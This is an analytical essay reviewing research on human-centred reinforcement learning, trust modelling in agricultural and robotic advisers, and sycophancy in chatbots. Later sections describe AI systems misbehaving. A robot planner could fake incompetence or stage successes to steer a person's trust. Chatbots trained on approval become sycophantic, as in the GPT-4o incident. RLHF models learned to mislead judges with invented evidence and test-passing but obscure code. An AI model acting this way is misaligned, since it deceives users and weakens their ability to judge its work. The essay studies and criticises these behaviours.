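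The method also estimates where the finished policy will be unreliable. It trains several networks on the same data and treats disagreement between them as a sign of risk. It then sets a threshold for danger based partly on how much the networks disagreed when the expert took over. In Kelly and colleagues' tests of simulated and real driving, HG-DAgger performed better than both cloning and DAgger.

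The dataset and the threshold both depend on the expert noticing trouble in time. If she stops paying attention after watching the car drive well for three hours, she will take over late or not at all. The software would then learn that dangerous situations are acceptable.

Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, also had people correct agents as they acted. In their two-dimensional simulator, five drones defend an airport against an enemy drone. Islam and colleagues report that correcting the agents' policies during operation helped the agents learn more than the other kinds of advice tested, and was less work for people than controlling the drones directly. However, unlike the drones that people controlled directly, the corrected agents had already been trained, so the lower workload may partly reflect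 their greater skill.

Xiao and colleagues write that demonstrations make it easier to teach an agent, especially for people who are not experts, but this is doubtful for any task that takes skill. Taylor, for example, names a pilot as someone who can demonstrate flying a plane. A farmer in her first season could tell the adviser which of two results she prefers, but she has no good records for it to copy.

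### Sharing the controls

An agent that learns from feedback or demonstrations may later work alone, but in shared autonomy a person stays at the controls because she knows something the agent doesn't, such as where she wants to go. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a copilot that treats the pilot's key presses as readings from another sensor and learns Q-values from them. Its reward combines a fixed penalty for generally dangerous behaviour, such as flying too fast, with feedback that depends on the pilot's goal. This feedback may be as simple as whether the attempt succeeded.

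The copilot could always take the action with the highest Q-value, but then pilots would no longer see the effects of their own inputs and would find it harder to correct themselves. Instead, it discards actions that are much worse than the best one and picks the remaining action that is closest to the pilot's. An action a is good enough if:

Q(s, a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α)(Q_max − Q_min)

Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest Q-values in that state, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the copilot tolerates. Suppose a tractor driver steers 10 degrees right, towards a ditch, and the copilot has these Q-values:

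| Steering | Q-value | Q-value minus the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 10° left | 2 | 10 |
| 5° left | 10 | 18 |
| Straight | 12 | 20 |
| 5° right | 8 | 16 |
| 10° right | −8 | 0 |

With α at 0.6, the copilot accepts only actions with at least 8 in the last column, so it replaces 10° right with 5° right, the closest action it accepts. With α at 0, it accepts only the best action and drives straight. With α at 1, it accepts every action, so the tractor goes into the ditch.

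Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with simulated pilots in Lunar Lander, a game in which the pilot has to land a spacecraft at a marked site. The copilot couldn't see the site.

| Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to change action | 15% | 28.7% | 75% | 18.6% |
| Sometimes takes the wrong action | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
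| Only steers sideways towards the site | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |
| No pilot | – | 2.6% | – | 15.6% |

On its own, the copilot rarely crashed but almost never landed in the right place. With each of the first two pilots, it landed successfully more often than either partner did alone.

A copilot that has adapted to one person may not suit another. In a separate test, a copilot trained with the slow pilot succeeded in 31 per cent of landings with that pilot, but in none with the pilot that only steered sideways. Personal training wasn't always necessary, though. A copilot trained without any pilot succeeded in 29 per cent of landings with the slow pilot.

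Twelve people then played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot, in an easier version of the game. All twelve landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot. Even with its help, they crashed more often than the copilot did alone, so letting them choose the landing site led to more crashes. Participants found the copilot particularly good at preventing crashes, but somewhat inconsistent and too forceful in steadying the craft. Four other people saw similar benefits when flying a real drone with a copilot, although Reddy and colleagues call that evidence "mainly anecdotal".

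### The drone-landing study

Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, ran a larger test with a real drone. Each of 28 participants made ten landings alone and ten with an RL assistant, on one of nine platforms whose distance was hard to judge. The assistant had to infer which platform the participant was aiming for from the flight so far, and the drone followed the average of the participant's and the assistant's commands.

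The assistant had trained only in simulation, with simulated pilots that varied in skill, speed, aggressiveness and willingness to follow its actions. Without a penalty in its reward for missing the intended platform, the assistant often guided unskilled simulated pilots to a safe landing on the wrong one. Training with a wider range of pilots also helped. In simulated tests, the assistant succeeded in 96.4 per cent of landings, compared with 81.6 per cent for a version trained with pilots that varied only in skill and willingness to follow.

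With real participants, the success rate rose from 51.4 per cent without the assistant to 98.2 per cent with it. The average landing error fell from 32.5 to 9.1 centimetres, and landings took about a third less time. The least successful participant landed successfully in only 10 per cent of attempts alone, but nobody fell below 90 per cent with help. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, participants reported significantly less workload on every measure except physical demand. This is strong evidence for effectiveness and usability, at least for short flights in a laboratory.

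The effect on understandability was mixed. Some participants liked how subtle the assistant was, and a few didn't notice it at all. Others complained that they couldn't tell what it was doing, and about a fifth suggested lights, sounds or other signals to show when the drone was above a platform or the assistant was acting. A pilot who doesn't notice the help may credit the good landings to her own skill, which would be dangerous the first time she flies without the assistant.

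### Choosing what to ask

An agent that asks people questions should choose the one whose answer will teach it the most. One common measure uses entropy, which is the uncertainty of an answer in bits. A yes-or-no answer that could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. The expected information from a question is:

information = entropy of the answer now − average entropy of the answer if the agent knew the person's priorities

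Suppose the farm adviser thinks the farmer is equally likely to put income or the stream first. It could ask her to compare any of three pairs of plans.

| Pair of plans | Prediction now | Prediction if it knew her priorities | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good for both income and the stream, one bad for both | 100% for the good plan | 100% for the good plan | 0 bits |
| One with more income, one with a cleaner stream | 50–50 | 90–10, in favour of her priority | 0.53 bits |
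| Two that are almost identical | 50–50 | 50–50 | 0 bits |

The agent should ask the second question. If it chose questions only by how unsure it was of the answer, it would rate the third just as highly, even though the farmer could only answer that one at random.

Xiao and colleagues describe a study by Ge and colleagues that used this kind of measure to learn a reward for self-driving cars in a simulator. They report a significantly better success rate in navigation, "up to 60%", but do not make clear whether that figure is the success rate or the improvement in it. A 60% success rate would be far too low for a real car.

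The measure doesn't include the burden of answering. Each question takes time and interrupts the farmer's work, and she may ignore an adviser for the rest of the year if it sends her questions during harvest. The most informative questions can also be the most tiring, because she has to choose between things she cares about. If she answers carelessly as a result, the agent learns less than predicted. MAPLE, another system that Xiao and colleagues review, therefore favours questions that are easy to answer as well as informative.

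An answer may also be informative without being useful. If the farmer's fields are miles from any stream, her view on streams won't change the advice. A sensible adviser would ask only if the answer could change its recommendation and the likely benefit was worth the interruption. Querying can make a system easier to teach, but Xiao and colleagues' high usability rating for it depends on the agent asking few questions at convenient times.

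### Language models as substitute teachers

Language models can reduce the number of questions people have to answer. Some systems use them to translate what a person wants into a form the agent can learn from. In Text2Reward (Xiao et al.), a language model turns a written description of a task into a program that calculates the reward, and people can then ask for changes in plain language. On robot tasks, policies trained with these programs performed about as well as those trained with human-designed rewards. The program is also easier to inspect than a neural network, but only for someone who can read code and spot flaws in how it calculates the reward.

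In other systems, a language model replaces the human teacher. Werner and colleagues used a language model to correct a robot as it learned to handle objects. The robot did better than it did with behavioural cloning, and as well as it did with a leading method that used human teachers. However, the language model could perceive little of its surroundings and relied on exact information from the simulator, which a robot in a barn wouldn't have. These results, like the others in Xiao and colleagues' review, come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well be better teachers.

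Wang and colleagues used several language models to judge a robot's behaviour and combined their verdicts, with a person available to refine them. Combining verdicts helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in about 6 per cent of cases. If they all make the same errors, perhaps because they learned from similar text, the majority will still be wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and the wrong verdicts will look correct because all the models agree.

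Synthetic feedback can also replace technical skill more easily than personal values. A language model may give accurate feedback on how gently a gripper should close around an egg, but its estimate of how much income this farmer would give up for her stream would only be a guess. Xiao and colleagues warn that synthetic feedback can misrepresent what users want and blur who is accountable for the result, and they recommend using it to supplement human oversight. This works best where people can check a sample of the synthetic judgements against their own.

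### Did the experiments measure trust?

Xiao and colleagues rate all four methods "high" or "moderate" for trust, but the main results of the experiments above show how well the methods work, not whether people trust the agents they produce. Reddy and colleagues counted successes and crashes and asked participants informally about the copilot. Kelly and colleagues compared how well policies drove, and Lee and colleagues used simulated teachers instead of people.

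At the end of the drone-landing study, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trust the actions of the assistant". About 39 per cent agreed, 46 per cent agreed strongly and the rest were neutral. In the team's earlier simulator study, *Learning to Assist Drone Landings* (2020), participants had been neutral on average. Backman and colleagues attribute this to the earlier assistant giving inconsistent help and acting forcefully on wrong guesses. The difference fits the idea that people trust a reliable partner, although the two studies also differed in many other ways.

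One question at the end can't show whether that trust was calibrated, because the assistant almost never failed and participants rarely had good reason to distrust it. Their behaviour gives some reason for concern. As their confidence grew, they flew faster, descended more aggressively and took less care over their aim, and some described themselves as reckless. Their average landing error rose significantly (in the statistical sense), from 8 centimetres early in the assisted flights to 11 centimetres in the last four, whereas they improved with practice when they flew alone.

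Four of the five failed landings with the assistant were also among the last four flights, a rate of 4 failures in 112 late landings compared with 1 in 168 earlier ones. With so few failures, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Backman and colleagues also suggest that participants may have been testing the assistant's limits out of curiosity, since little was at stake. Even the late landings were much better than unassisted ones, so relying on the assistant was sensible overall. But if trust leads people to take more risks, a high trust rating could indicate a safety problem as well as a success.

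It also matters whose trust is being rated. A farmer who has spent a season correcting her adviser may trust it because she knows what she taught it, or because she has put so much work into it. Her neighbour, who buys the finished adviser, has neither reason to trust it. If the adviser learned her habits and priorities, it may also suit him less well, just as the copilot trained with one simulated pilot was less suitable for another.

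HG-DAgger already collects data that could help show whether experts rely on a policy too much or too little. Each takeover marks a moment when the expert was no longer willing to rely on the policy. Researchers could replay those moments in a simulator and let the policy continue to see whether it would have failed. Needless takeovers would indicate under-reliance, and failures that the expert let happen would indicate over-reliance.

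## Can trust be calculated, and should an agent be trained to win it?

Researchers usually measure trust after an agent has finished training. Xiao and colleagues calculate it during training, so they can reward the agent for raising it. Their first case study does this for a fertiliser adviser, and their third tries to predict how much a person will trust an AI over 200 rounds of a gambling game. Companies that train chatbots on users' approval do something similar on a far larger scale.

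### A trust score for fertiliser plans

The fertiliser adviser learned in Gym-DSSAT, a crop simulator, with soil data from an experimental field in Iowa and the weather of 1999. On each simulated day it chose how much nitrogen to spread, and it earned this reward:

Rₜ = 0.07087Y − 0.39Nₜ − 1.95Lₜ at harvest

Rₜ = −0.39Nₜ − 1.95Lₜ on other days

Y is the maize yield, Nₜ is the nitrogen spread on day t, and Lₜ is the nitrate that leaches out of the soil that day, all in kilograms per hectare.

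The agent also had a second objective, a trust score. Xiao and colleagues wrote a formula for each of the three qualities that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman thought people judge, and multiplied the results:

Trust = ability × benevolence × integrity

Ability = (Y / 8649) × (214 / (N + 1)) × (2 / (|F − 2| + 2))

Benevolence = 1 − |L − 0.26| / 0.26

Integrity = 1

Here N and L are totals for the season and F is the number of times the farmer spreads fertiliser. Ability rises with yield, measured against the US average for 1999, and falls as the plan uses more nitrogen. Ability is highest with two applications, the middle of the typical range of one to three. Benevolence is highest when leaching equals that of the expert plan built into the simulator. Integrity is always 1, the maximum, because Xiao and colleagues assume that a research group with outstanding expertise developed the agent and that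 its policies are transparent and fair. They developed the agent, so they are rating their own integrity, which might be the quality a sceptical farmer most wants to check.

Training with two objectives produces a range of policies, none of which can be improved on one objective without doing worse on the other. Xiao and colleagues picked a "trust-aware" policy from this range and compared it with the expert plan and with a "trust-agnostic" policy, which maximises only the reward.

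| | Trust-aware | Trust-agnostic | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 583 | 585 | 568 |
| Yield (kg/ha) | 9,165 | 9,248 | 9,248 |
| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | 170 | 180 | 224 |
| Nitrate leaching (kg/ha) | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Applications | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Trust score, as published | 0.715 | 0.012 | 0.678 |
| Trust score, recalculated | 0.714 | 0.125 | 0.678 |

The last row, which is not in the survey, applies the published formulas to the published outcomes. Its scores agree with those of Xiao and colleagues for the trust-aware policy and the expert plan. For the trust-agnostic policy, the score is about ten times the published one, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, but the order of the three stays the same. Xiao and colleagues also write that the trust-aware policy "Pareto-dominates" the other strategies, meaning it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one.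 It does dominate the expert plan, but the trust-agnostic policy earns 2 points more reward than the trust-aware policy.

### A high score for spreading nothing

A more serious fault is that the formula divides by the nitrogen used plus one, which strongly favours a plan that uses no nitrogen. Xiao and colleagues don't discuss this case, but suppose, for illustration, that an unfertilised field yields half the benchmark, about 4,325 kg, and leaches 0.05 kg of nitrate. Ability is then 0.5 × 214 × 0.5 = 53.5 and benevolence is 0.19, so the trust score is about 10. That is about 14 times the trust-aware policy's score, even though the farmer loses half her crop.

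The reward would fall to about 306, so the agent's choice would depend on how much weight the developers gave each objective. But giving more weight to trust would push the agent towards a plan that no farmer would trust.

The formula gives the trust-agnostic policy only 0.35 for benevolence because it leaches less nitrate than the expert plan. Xiao and colleagues argue that farmers may suspect such an agent of putting the environment before their interests. Some farmers may, but one who cares about her neighbours' stream would think better of an adviser that kept nitrate out of it. The penalty also applies even when the cleaner plan costs the farmer nothing.

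Farmers would have good reason to dislike the trust-agnostic policy, which requires seven trips with the spreader. Xiao and colleagues attribute the many small doses to the agent trying to reduce leaching. Yet the policy leaches only 0.05 kg less than the trust-aware one, a difference of 0.1 points of reward. The reward left out the farmer's time, so it included no penalty for the extra trips. If it had subtracted more than about 0.4 points per trip, the two-application plan would have earned the higher reward without any trust formula.

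### What farmers thought of the plans

Xiao and colleagues write in their conclusion that the trust-aware framework significantly increased farmers' acceptance "in user studies", but they cite no such study there, and their case study reports only simulations. Members of the same group did ask farmers for a companion paper, *Developing and Integrating Trust Modeling into Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jang and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 71 people, mostly from the American Midwest, and analysed 54 usable responses.

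The farmers ranked five fertiliser plans for the same field and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5, without knowing whether an expert or an AI had produced it. Then they learned each plan's source, aim and expected results, and ranked and rated the plans again. The four AI plans came from agents with different rewards. Some of these rewards penalised nitrate leaching, some deducted $3 for the labour of each application, and one did both.

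| Plan | Costs added to the reward | Applications | Net income per acre | Trust before | Trust after | Preference after | Formula's trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | – | 1 | $684 | 3.42 | 3.67 | 2.91 | 0.01 |
| AI 1 | Leaching | 8 | $693 | 3.04 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 0.0002 |
| AI 2 | Neither | 6 | $700 | 3.52 | 3.39 | 2.96 | 0.01 |
| AI 3 | Leaching and labour | 3 | $708 | 3.30 | 3.58 | 2.83 | 0.04 |
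| AI 4 | Labour | 4 | $707 | 3.21 | 3.39 | 3.70 | 0.04 |

When developers count the farmer's time, as they do in AI 3 but not in AI 1, the number of applications falls from eight to three, income rises by $15 an acre, and farmers' trust after the explanations is 3.58 instead of 3.13.

After the explanations, farmers gave the expert plan the highest trust rating but clearly preferred AI 4. Many said that net income mattered most to them, but income alone can't explain their preference, because AI 3 earned a dollar more than AI 4 and came fourth. Wang and colleagues report that some farmers disapproved of efforts to reduce leaching, which AI 3 made openly. An agent that maximised these farmers' trust would therefore have given them different advice from one that maximised their preference.

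Wang and colleagues used the survey to write a stricter trust formula than the one in the case study:

Ability = (Y / 8649) × 1 / cosh(0.1(N − 196)) × 0.5 / |F − 2.5| × (M + 1) / (F + 1)

Benevolence = e^(−((L − 0.14) / 0.1)²)

M is the number of applications in April and May, when most farmers said they wanted to fertilise. The function cosh equals 1 at zero and rises steeply on both sides, so a plan that uses 20 kg more or less than 196 kg of nitrogen loses about three-quarters of its ability score. A plan can therefore no longer score well by spreading nothing. The best level of leaching is now 0.14 kg, because the most popular plan, AI 4, produced that amount. But farmers may have liked AI 4 for its income or schedule and paid no attention to its nitrate leaching.

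The formula's scores for the four AI plans roughly follow the farmers' trust ratings, but this is weak support because Wang and colleagues built the formula from the same survey. The formula fails badly for the expert plan. It gives 0.01 to this plan, which farmers trusted most, while the formula in the case study gives 0.678 to a plan with exactly the same yield, nitrogen, leaching and number of applications. Wang and colleagues suggest that farmers trusted human expertise in general and had not examined the plan closely. That may explain part of the gap, but farmers had already given the plan the second-highest trust rating before they knew it came from an expert.

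None of the 54 farmers saw the trust-aware plan. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say only that they based the formula on what farmers had told them. The plan's trust score of 0.867 therefore comes from the same formula the agent was trained to maximise. When Wang, Jang and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Smart Agricultural Technology*, they still promised "socially acceptable" recommendations in the abstract, though nobody has yet shown that the recommendations are socially acceptable.

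### The same dose in a drought

Wang and colleagues also simulated warmer and drier versions of 1999 and retrained both agents for each. The table shows some of the results. The rewards are higher than in the case study because the weights are different.

| Weather | Nitrogen, trust-aware (kg/ha) | Nitrogen, trust-agnostic (kg/ha) | Reward, trust-aware | Reward, trust-agnostic | Trust score, trust-aware |
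|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 1999 | 190 | 180 | 1,747 | 1,763 | 0.867 |
| 2°C warmer | 190 | 120 | 1,771 | 1,847 | 0.710 |
| 5°C warmer | 190 | 60 | 792 | 981 | 0.33 |
| 40% less rain | 190 | 140 | 1,524 | 1,534 | 0.11 |
| 80% less rain | 190 | 100 | 642 | 809 | 0.067 |

The trust-aware agent recommended 190 kg of nitrogen every time, because the formula lowers the trust score of any plan that departs from what farmers said they do in a normal year, whatever the weather. With 80 per cent less rain, it used 90 kg more nitrogen than the trust-agnostic agent, and its maize yield was slightly lower. A farmer facing drought might well trust an adviser more if it told her to save her fertiliser.

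The trust score also fell in dry weather. With 20 per cent less rain, the trust-aware plan's yield fell by less than 4 per cent, but its score dropped from 0.867 to 0.14. Less rain had washed less nitrate out of the soil, and the benevolence formula, strangely, penalises that. Wang and colleagues conclude that the formula needs recalibrating for dry conditions. Until then, an agent trained on it will stick most closely to farmers' old habits in dry years, when farmers most need advice to change them.

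### Inferring trust from a gambling game

In their third case study, Xiao and colleagues infer trust from people's behaviour. Several undergraduates each played 200 rounds on five slot machines. Each machine had a fixed probability of awarding its prize of between 2 and 10 points, and otherwise awarded 1 point. In each round, the AI recommended the machine with the highest expected reward, and in a fifth of the rounds it explained its choice by comparing the best two machines. The student could then pick any machine. After every fifth round, the student estimated, as a percentage, how likely they were to follow the AI.

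The AI always recommends the best machine, so a student is right to always follow it. The experiment can detect too little trust but not over-reliance, because the AI never gives poor advice.

To model the students, Xiao and colleagues treated each one as an RL agent with two states: S₁, following the AI, and S₀, deciding independently. Both states start with a value of 0. When a student who was in state A moves to state B, which may be the same state, and receives reward R, the model updates the value of A:

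V(A) ← V(A) + α(R + γ(V(B) − V(A)))

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how much one reward can change the estimate. A curve fitted to each student's choices then converts the difference between V(S₁) and V(S₀) into the probability that the student will follow the AI.

This looks like temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, but one bracket is in a different place. The standard update is:

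V(A) ← V(A) + α(R + γV(B) − V(A))

The standard version subtracts the whole old estimate, so a value falls when rewards are lower than expected. In the published version, V(B) and V(A) cancel out whenever the student stays in the same state, so the update adds αR. Because every round gives at least 1 point, the value of following the AI rises each time a student follows it twice in a row, even if the advice is terrible.

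Suppose a student follows an AI whose advice earns 8 points a round for 100 rounds and then, after a fault, 1 point a round for the next 100. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the published update raises the value of following the AI from 0 to 80 before the fault and then to 90 after it, even though the advice has become worse. The standard update raises it to about 51 and then lowers it to 25.

The bracket may be a misprint, and the researchers' software may have used the standard rule. Even under that rule, a student who followed the AI from the start would never learn the value of ignoring it. The value of S₀ would stay at 0, and following the AI would look better however small the reward.

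Xiao and colleagues tested the model against the students' own estimates of how likely they were to follow the AI, and report results for four students. They used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting that student's average estimate. The model scored 0.640 and 0.623 for the first two students, −2.43 for the third and −6.48 for the fourth. The third student followed the AI almost every time and gave nearly constant estimates, so even small errors produced a negative score. The fourth student's trust fluctuated, and the model's squared errors were about seven and a half times as large as if it had always predicted the average.

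The survey's conclusion that the model "successfully reproduced" how users come to rely more or less on AI advice holds for at most two of the four users. Both trusted the AI more as the game went on, so almost any rising curve might have fitted them, and Xiao and colleagues don't compare the model with a simpler one. They are more careful when discussing the results, where they write that the model performs poorly for people who are very consistent or very changeable.

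The error would matter most in the use they propose, in which future agents would estimate trust while working, act more cautiously when it is low and take more autonomy when it is high. With the published update, the estimate of a user's trust would rise through habit alone, so the agent would take over more decisions from people who had stopped questioning it.

### Planning around a person's trust

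Developers can also leave trust out of the reward and have the agent estimate it instead. *Planning with trust for human-robot collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) does this with a trust-POMDP, a partially observable Markov decision process in which the person's trust, θ, is the part of the state that the agent can't observe.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), another account of this work, describes two models inside the planner, which the researchers learned from online participants. One gives the probability of each new level of trust after the robot succeeds or fails:

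p(θₜ₊₁ | θₜ, eₜ₊₁), where e is the robot's performance

The other predicts what the person will do, such as stepping in, given the situation, the robot's action and the person's current trust.

Suppose a robot is clearing a table with a woman it has never met, and initially assigns equal probability to her trust being high or low. It reaches for a wine glass. If a person with high trust would leave the glass to the robot 90 per cent of the time, and a person with low trust 40 per cent, then her leaving it raises the probability that her trust is high from 50 to 69 per cent (0.45 divided by 0.65). If the robot then puts the glass away safely, the first model will raise the estimate again.

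Chen and colleagues tested the planner on a table-clearing task with 201 participants in simulation and 20 who worked with a real robot. For each object, participants could let the robot try to clear it or move it to a tray themselves. The trust-POMDP improved the team's performance, but the results suggested that maximising trust for its own sake may not.

For example, suppose the team earns 5 points if the robot clears a glass, loses 10 if the robot breaks it, and gets nothing if the person takes over. When the person trusts it with the glass, a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time earns the team 3.5 points on average, while one that succeeds half the time loses 2.5. If the success rate is below two-thirds, the team does better when the person doesn't trust the robot with glasses. A planner that maximises the team's points will take this into account, but one that maximises trust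 would still try to get the person to let the robot clear the glass.

The gains can be small. *Do You Trust the Process?*, a 2025 study, simulates an organisation that provides services to a community whose members are more likely to accept them if they trust the organisation. It also treats trust as part of the state, and trust matters because people can benefit from the services they accept. The trust-aware and trust-unaware algorithms followed similar trends, and the trust-aware one did best on fairness and average trust only under certain settings, when the community's trust started fairly high. This is disappointing because an organisation that people distrust has the most to gain from such a method.

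Trust is also difficult to estimate. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) extends the approach to robots that plan routes. It measures trust with a seven-point questionnaire and treats a person's decision to take over as evidence of how much she trusts the robot. But she may take over because she is in a hurry or enjoys driving. If the robot interprets this as distrust, it may try to regain trust it never lost.

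A planner that can predict how a robot's actions change a person's trust can also choose actions to manage that trust. It might have the robot clear the plastic bottles before the glasses so that she sees a run of successes. This is harmless if the robot is equally good with glasses. If it is worse with them, she will trust it too much with the glasses because she has only seen it handle bottles.

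An agent may also increase the team's reward by lowering a person's trust. Suppose the robot breaks half the glasses it picks up. Dropping a bottle on purpose would lose the team 1 point, but the person would then take the next glass herself, which would save 2.5 points, so the best plan for the team would be for the robot to fake incompetence. An on-screen message that the robot breaks half the glasses it picks up would have the same effect without losing any points, and it would be true. Designers should therefore give an agent honest ways to change a person's trust and rule out dishonest ones, even if those would increase the team's reward.

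All this assumes that the reward reflects what the team needs. If a vendor's reward for a farm adviser included subscription renewals, the same planning method would identify when a farmer was close to cancelling and select advice to keep her subscribed.

### When approval is the reward

Developers usually train a chatbot with a reward model learned from people's judgements of its answers, and rarely write a formula for trust. If people approve of answers that agree with them, the chatbot can learn sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

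Training a chatbot to win approval can teach it to give wrong answers even when people mostly prefer the truth. Imagine that users approve of 60 per cent of answers that are correct and blunt, 75 per cent that are correct and friendly, 20 per cent that are wrong and blunt, and 80 per cent that are wrong and flattering. With equal numbers of each kind, users approve of 67.5 per cent of correct answers and only 50 per cent of wrong ones, so approval looks like a decent guide to accuracy. But a chatbot trained to maximise approval will settle on wrong and flattering answers, because users approve of those most often.

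On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

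Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. User approval was part of both the training signal and the evidence that the training had worked, so it was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy.

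People may also approve of wrong answers because they can't spot the mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems, with only a few minutes for each. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model was better at convincing people that it was right, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs.

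Without being told to deceive anyone, the models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read. The models were small and are now old, and the judges had little time, so the figures are weak evidence about today's systems. But training on people's approval increased their over-reliance on the models, and that mechanism is still important.

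Later studies measured how common sycophancy was. For *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues disputed three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in about 58 per cent of cases, from wrong to right in 43.5 per cent of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7 per cent. A developer who tried to prevent all such changes would also stop the model accepting valid corrections.

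Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A company that chose between models by asking users which they trusted more would have picked the one that gave worse advice.

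One remedy is to rate answers for sycophancy and use the ratings as a reward in training, as OpenAI reports doing in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On OpenAI's own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for a recent version of GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. How much this improvement means depends on how well the scoring distinguishes a model that gives in from one that agrees because the user is right. These studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better or worse.

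### When trust can be a target

User approval is a reasonable training target when the system's only purpose is to please the user. If a listener enjoys a recommended song, the recommendation was good, and there is no hidden fact she could be wrong about. Approval is also a reasonable target for a chatbot's tone, provided that a separate reward keeps its content accurate.

Developers can train an agent for appropriate reliance when its advice can be right or wrong and they find out soon enough which it was. They would reward the agent when a user follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, and penalise it otherwise. If the agent earned a point each time a user followed its advice, it would get 90 points each from A and B, two of the invented users compared earlier. If it instead earned a point for each correct decision, it would get 82 from A and 90 from B, so it would gain by helping A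 to recognise bad advice.

A farm adviser seldom gets that information in time, nor does a chatbot giving marriage advice. In such cases, developers should measure trust but keep it out of the reward. Low trust can be a valuable sign that the reward leaves something out. If farmers dislike a plan with eight applications, for example, developers should include the cost of the farmers' labour in the reward. If they add a trust score instead, the agent may find a way to raise the score without reducing the labour.

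A measurement of trust is also more informative if the agent has never trained on it. The trust-aware fertiliser plan still needs to be tested this way. Researchers could show both this plan and the 190 kg plan for a severe drought to farmers who took no part in the first survey, and see whether they trust the trust-aware plan and reject the 190 kg one.

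## Why is a better algorithm not enough?

The fertiliser adviser recommended seven trips with the spreader because its reward left out the farmer's time. Its learning algorithm was working properly, and a better one would only have found the same plan sooner.

Xiao and colleagues end their survey by calling for a move beyond "isolated technical solutions" and making four proposals. Agents should estimate how much a user trusts them and adjust their independence accordingly. They should switch between ways of working with people, for example from sharing the controls to asking questions. They should give causal explanations and learn from people's feedback on those explanations. Finally, language models should put an agent's strategy into plain words and pass people's comments back to the agent.

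These proposals are mostly for more software, though the survey contains other ideas. Xiao and colleagues want to try their clinic robot in real clinics and collect ethical rules from a wider range of people. They also review work by Raees and colleagues, who found that few studies let users contest or change how an AI system works, and who want users to help design it. None of these ideas is among the four main proposals. A developer could build all four into the fertiliser adviser and still not know that farmers dislike extra trips if she didn't ask them.

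The case against relying on technical fixes therefore has to come mainly from other research. Taylor divides an RL project into five phases. People identify a problem that suits RL, formulate it as states, actions and rewards, train the agent, decide whether to deploy it, and maintain it as conditions change. A better learning algorithm mainly improves training. Taylor concedes that better algorithms may reduce the need for people in the other phases, but in 2023 he thought full autonomy in identifying, formulating and deploying a project was unlikely in the near future. Text2Reward showed that language models can already draft a reward function. The decision to deploy is harder to automate because whoever makes it accepts a risk on behalf of other people.

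### The same accuracy with different people

A better algorithm would be enough only if its accuracy predicted how well people perform with it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. MIT Sloan (2024) described it as the first large-scale meta-analysis of the question.

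The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive number means that people and AI together did better than the baseline.

| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
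| The better of the two, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People clearly did better with AI than without it. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size (g) of 0.64 means that a randomly chosen person with AI would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 67 per cent of the time. But people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The exceptions were tasks where people alone outperformed the AI alone, and perhaps open-ended creation tasks, such as producing a text or an image. The average gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 results, but it differed significantly from the loss in decision tasks.

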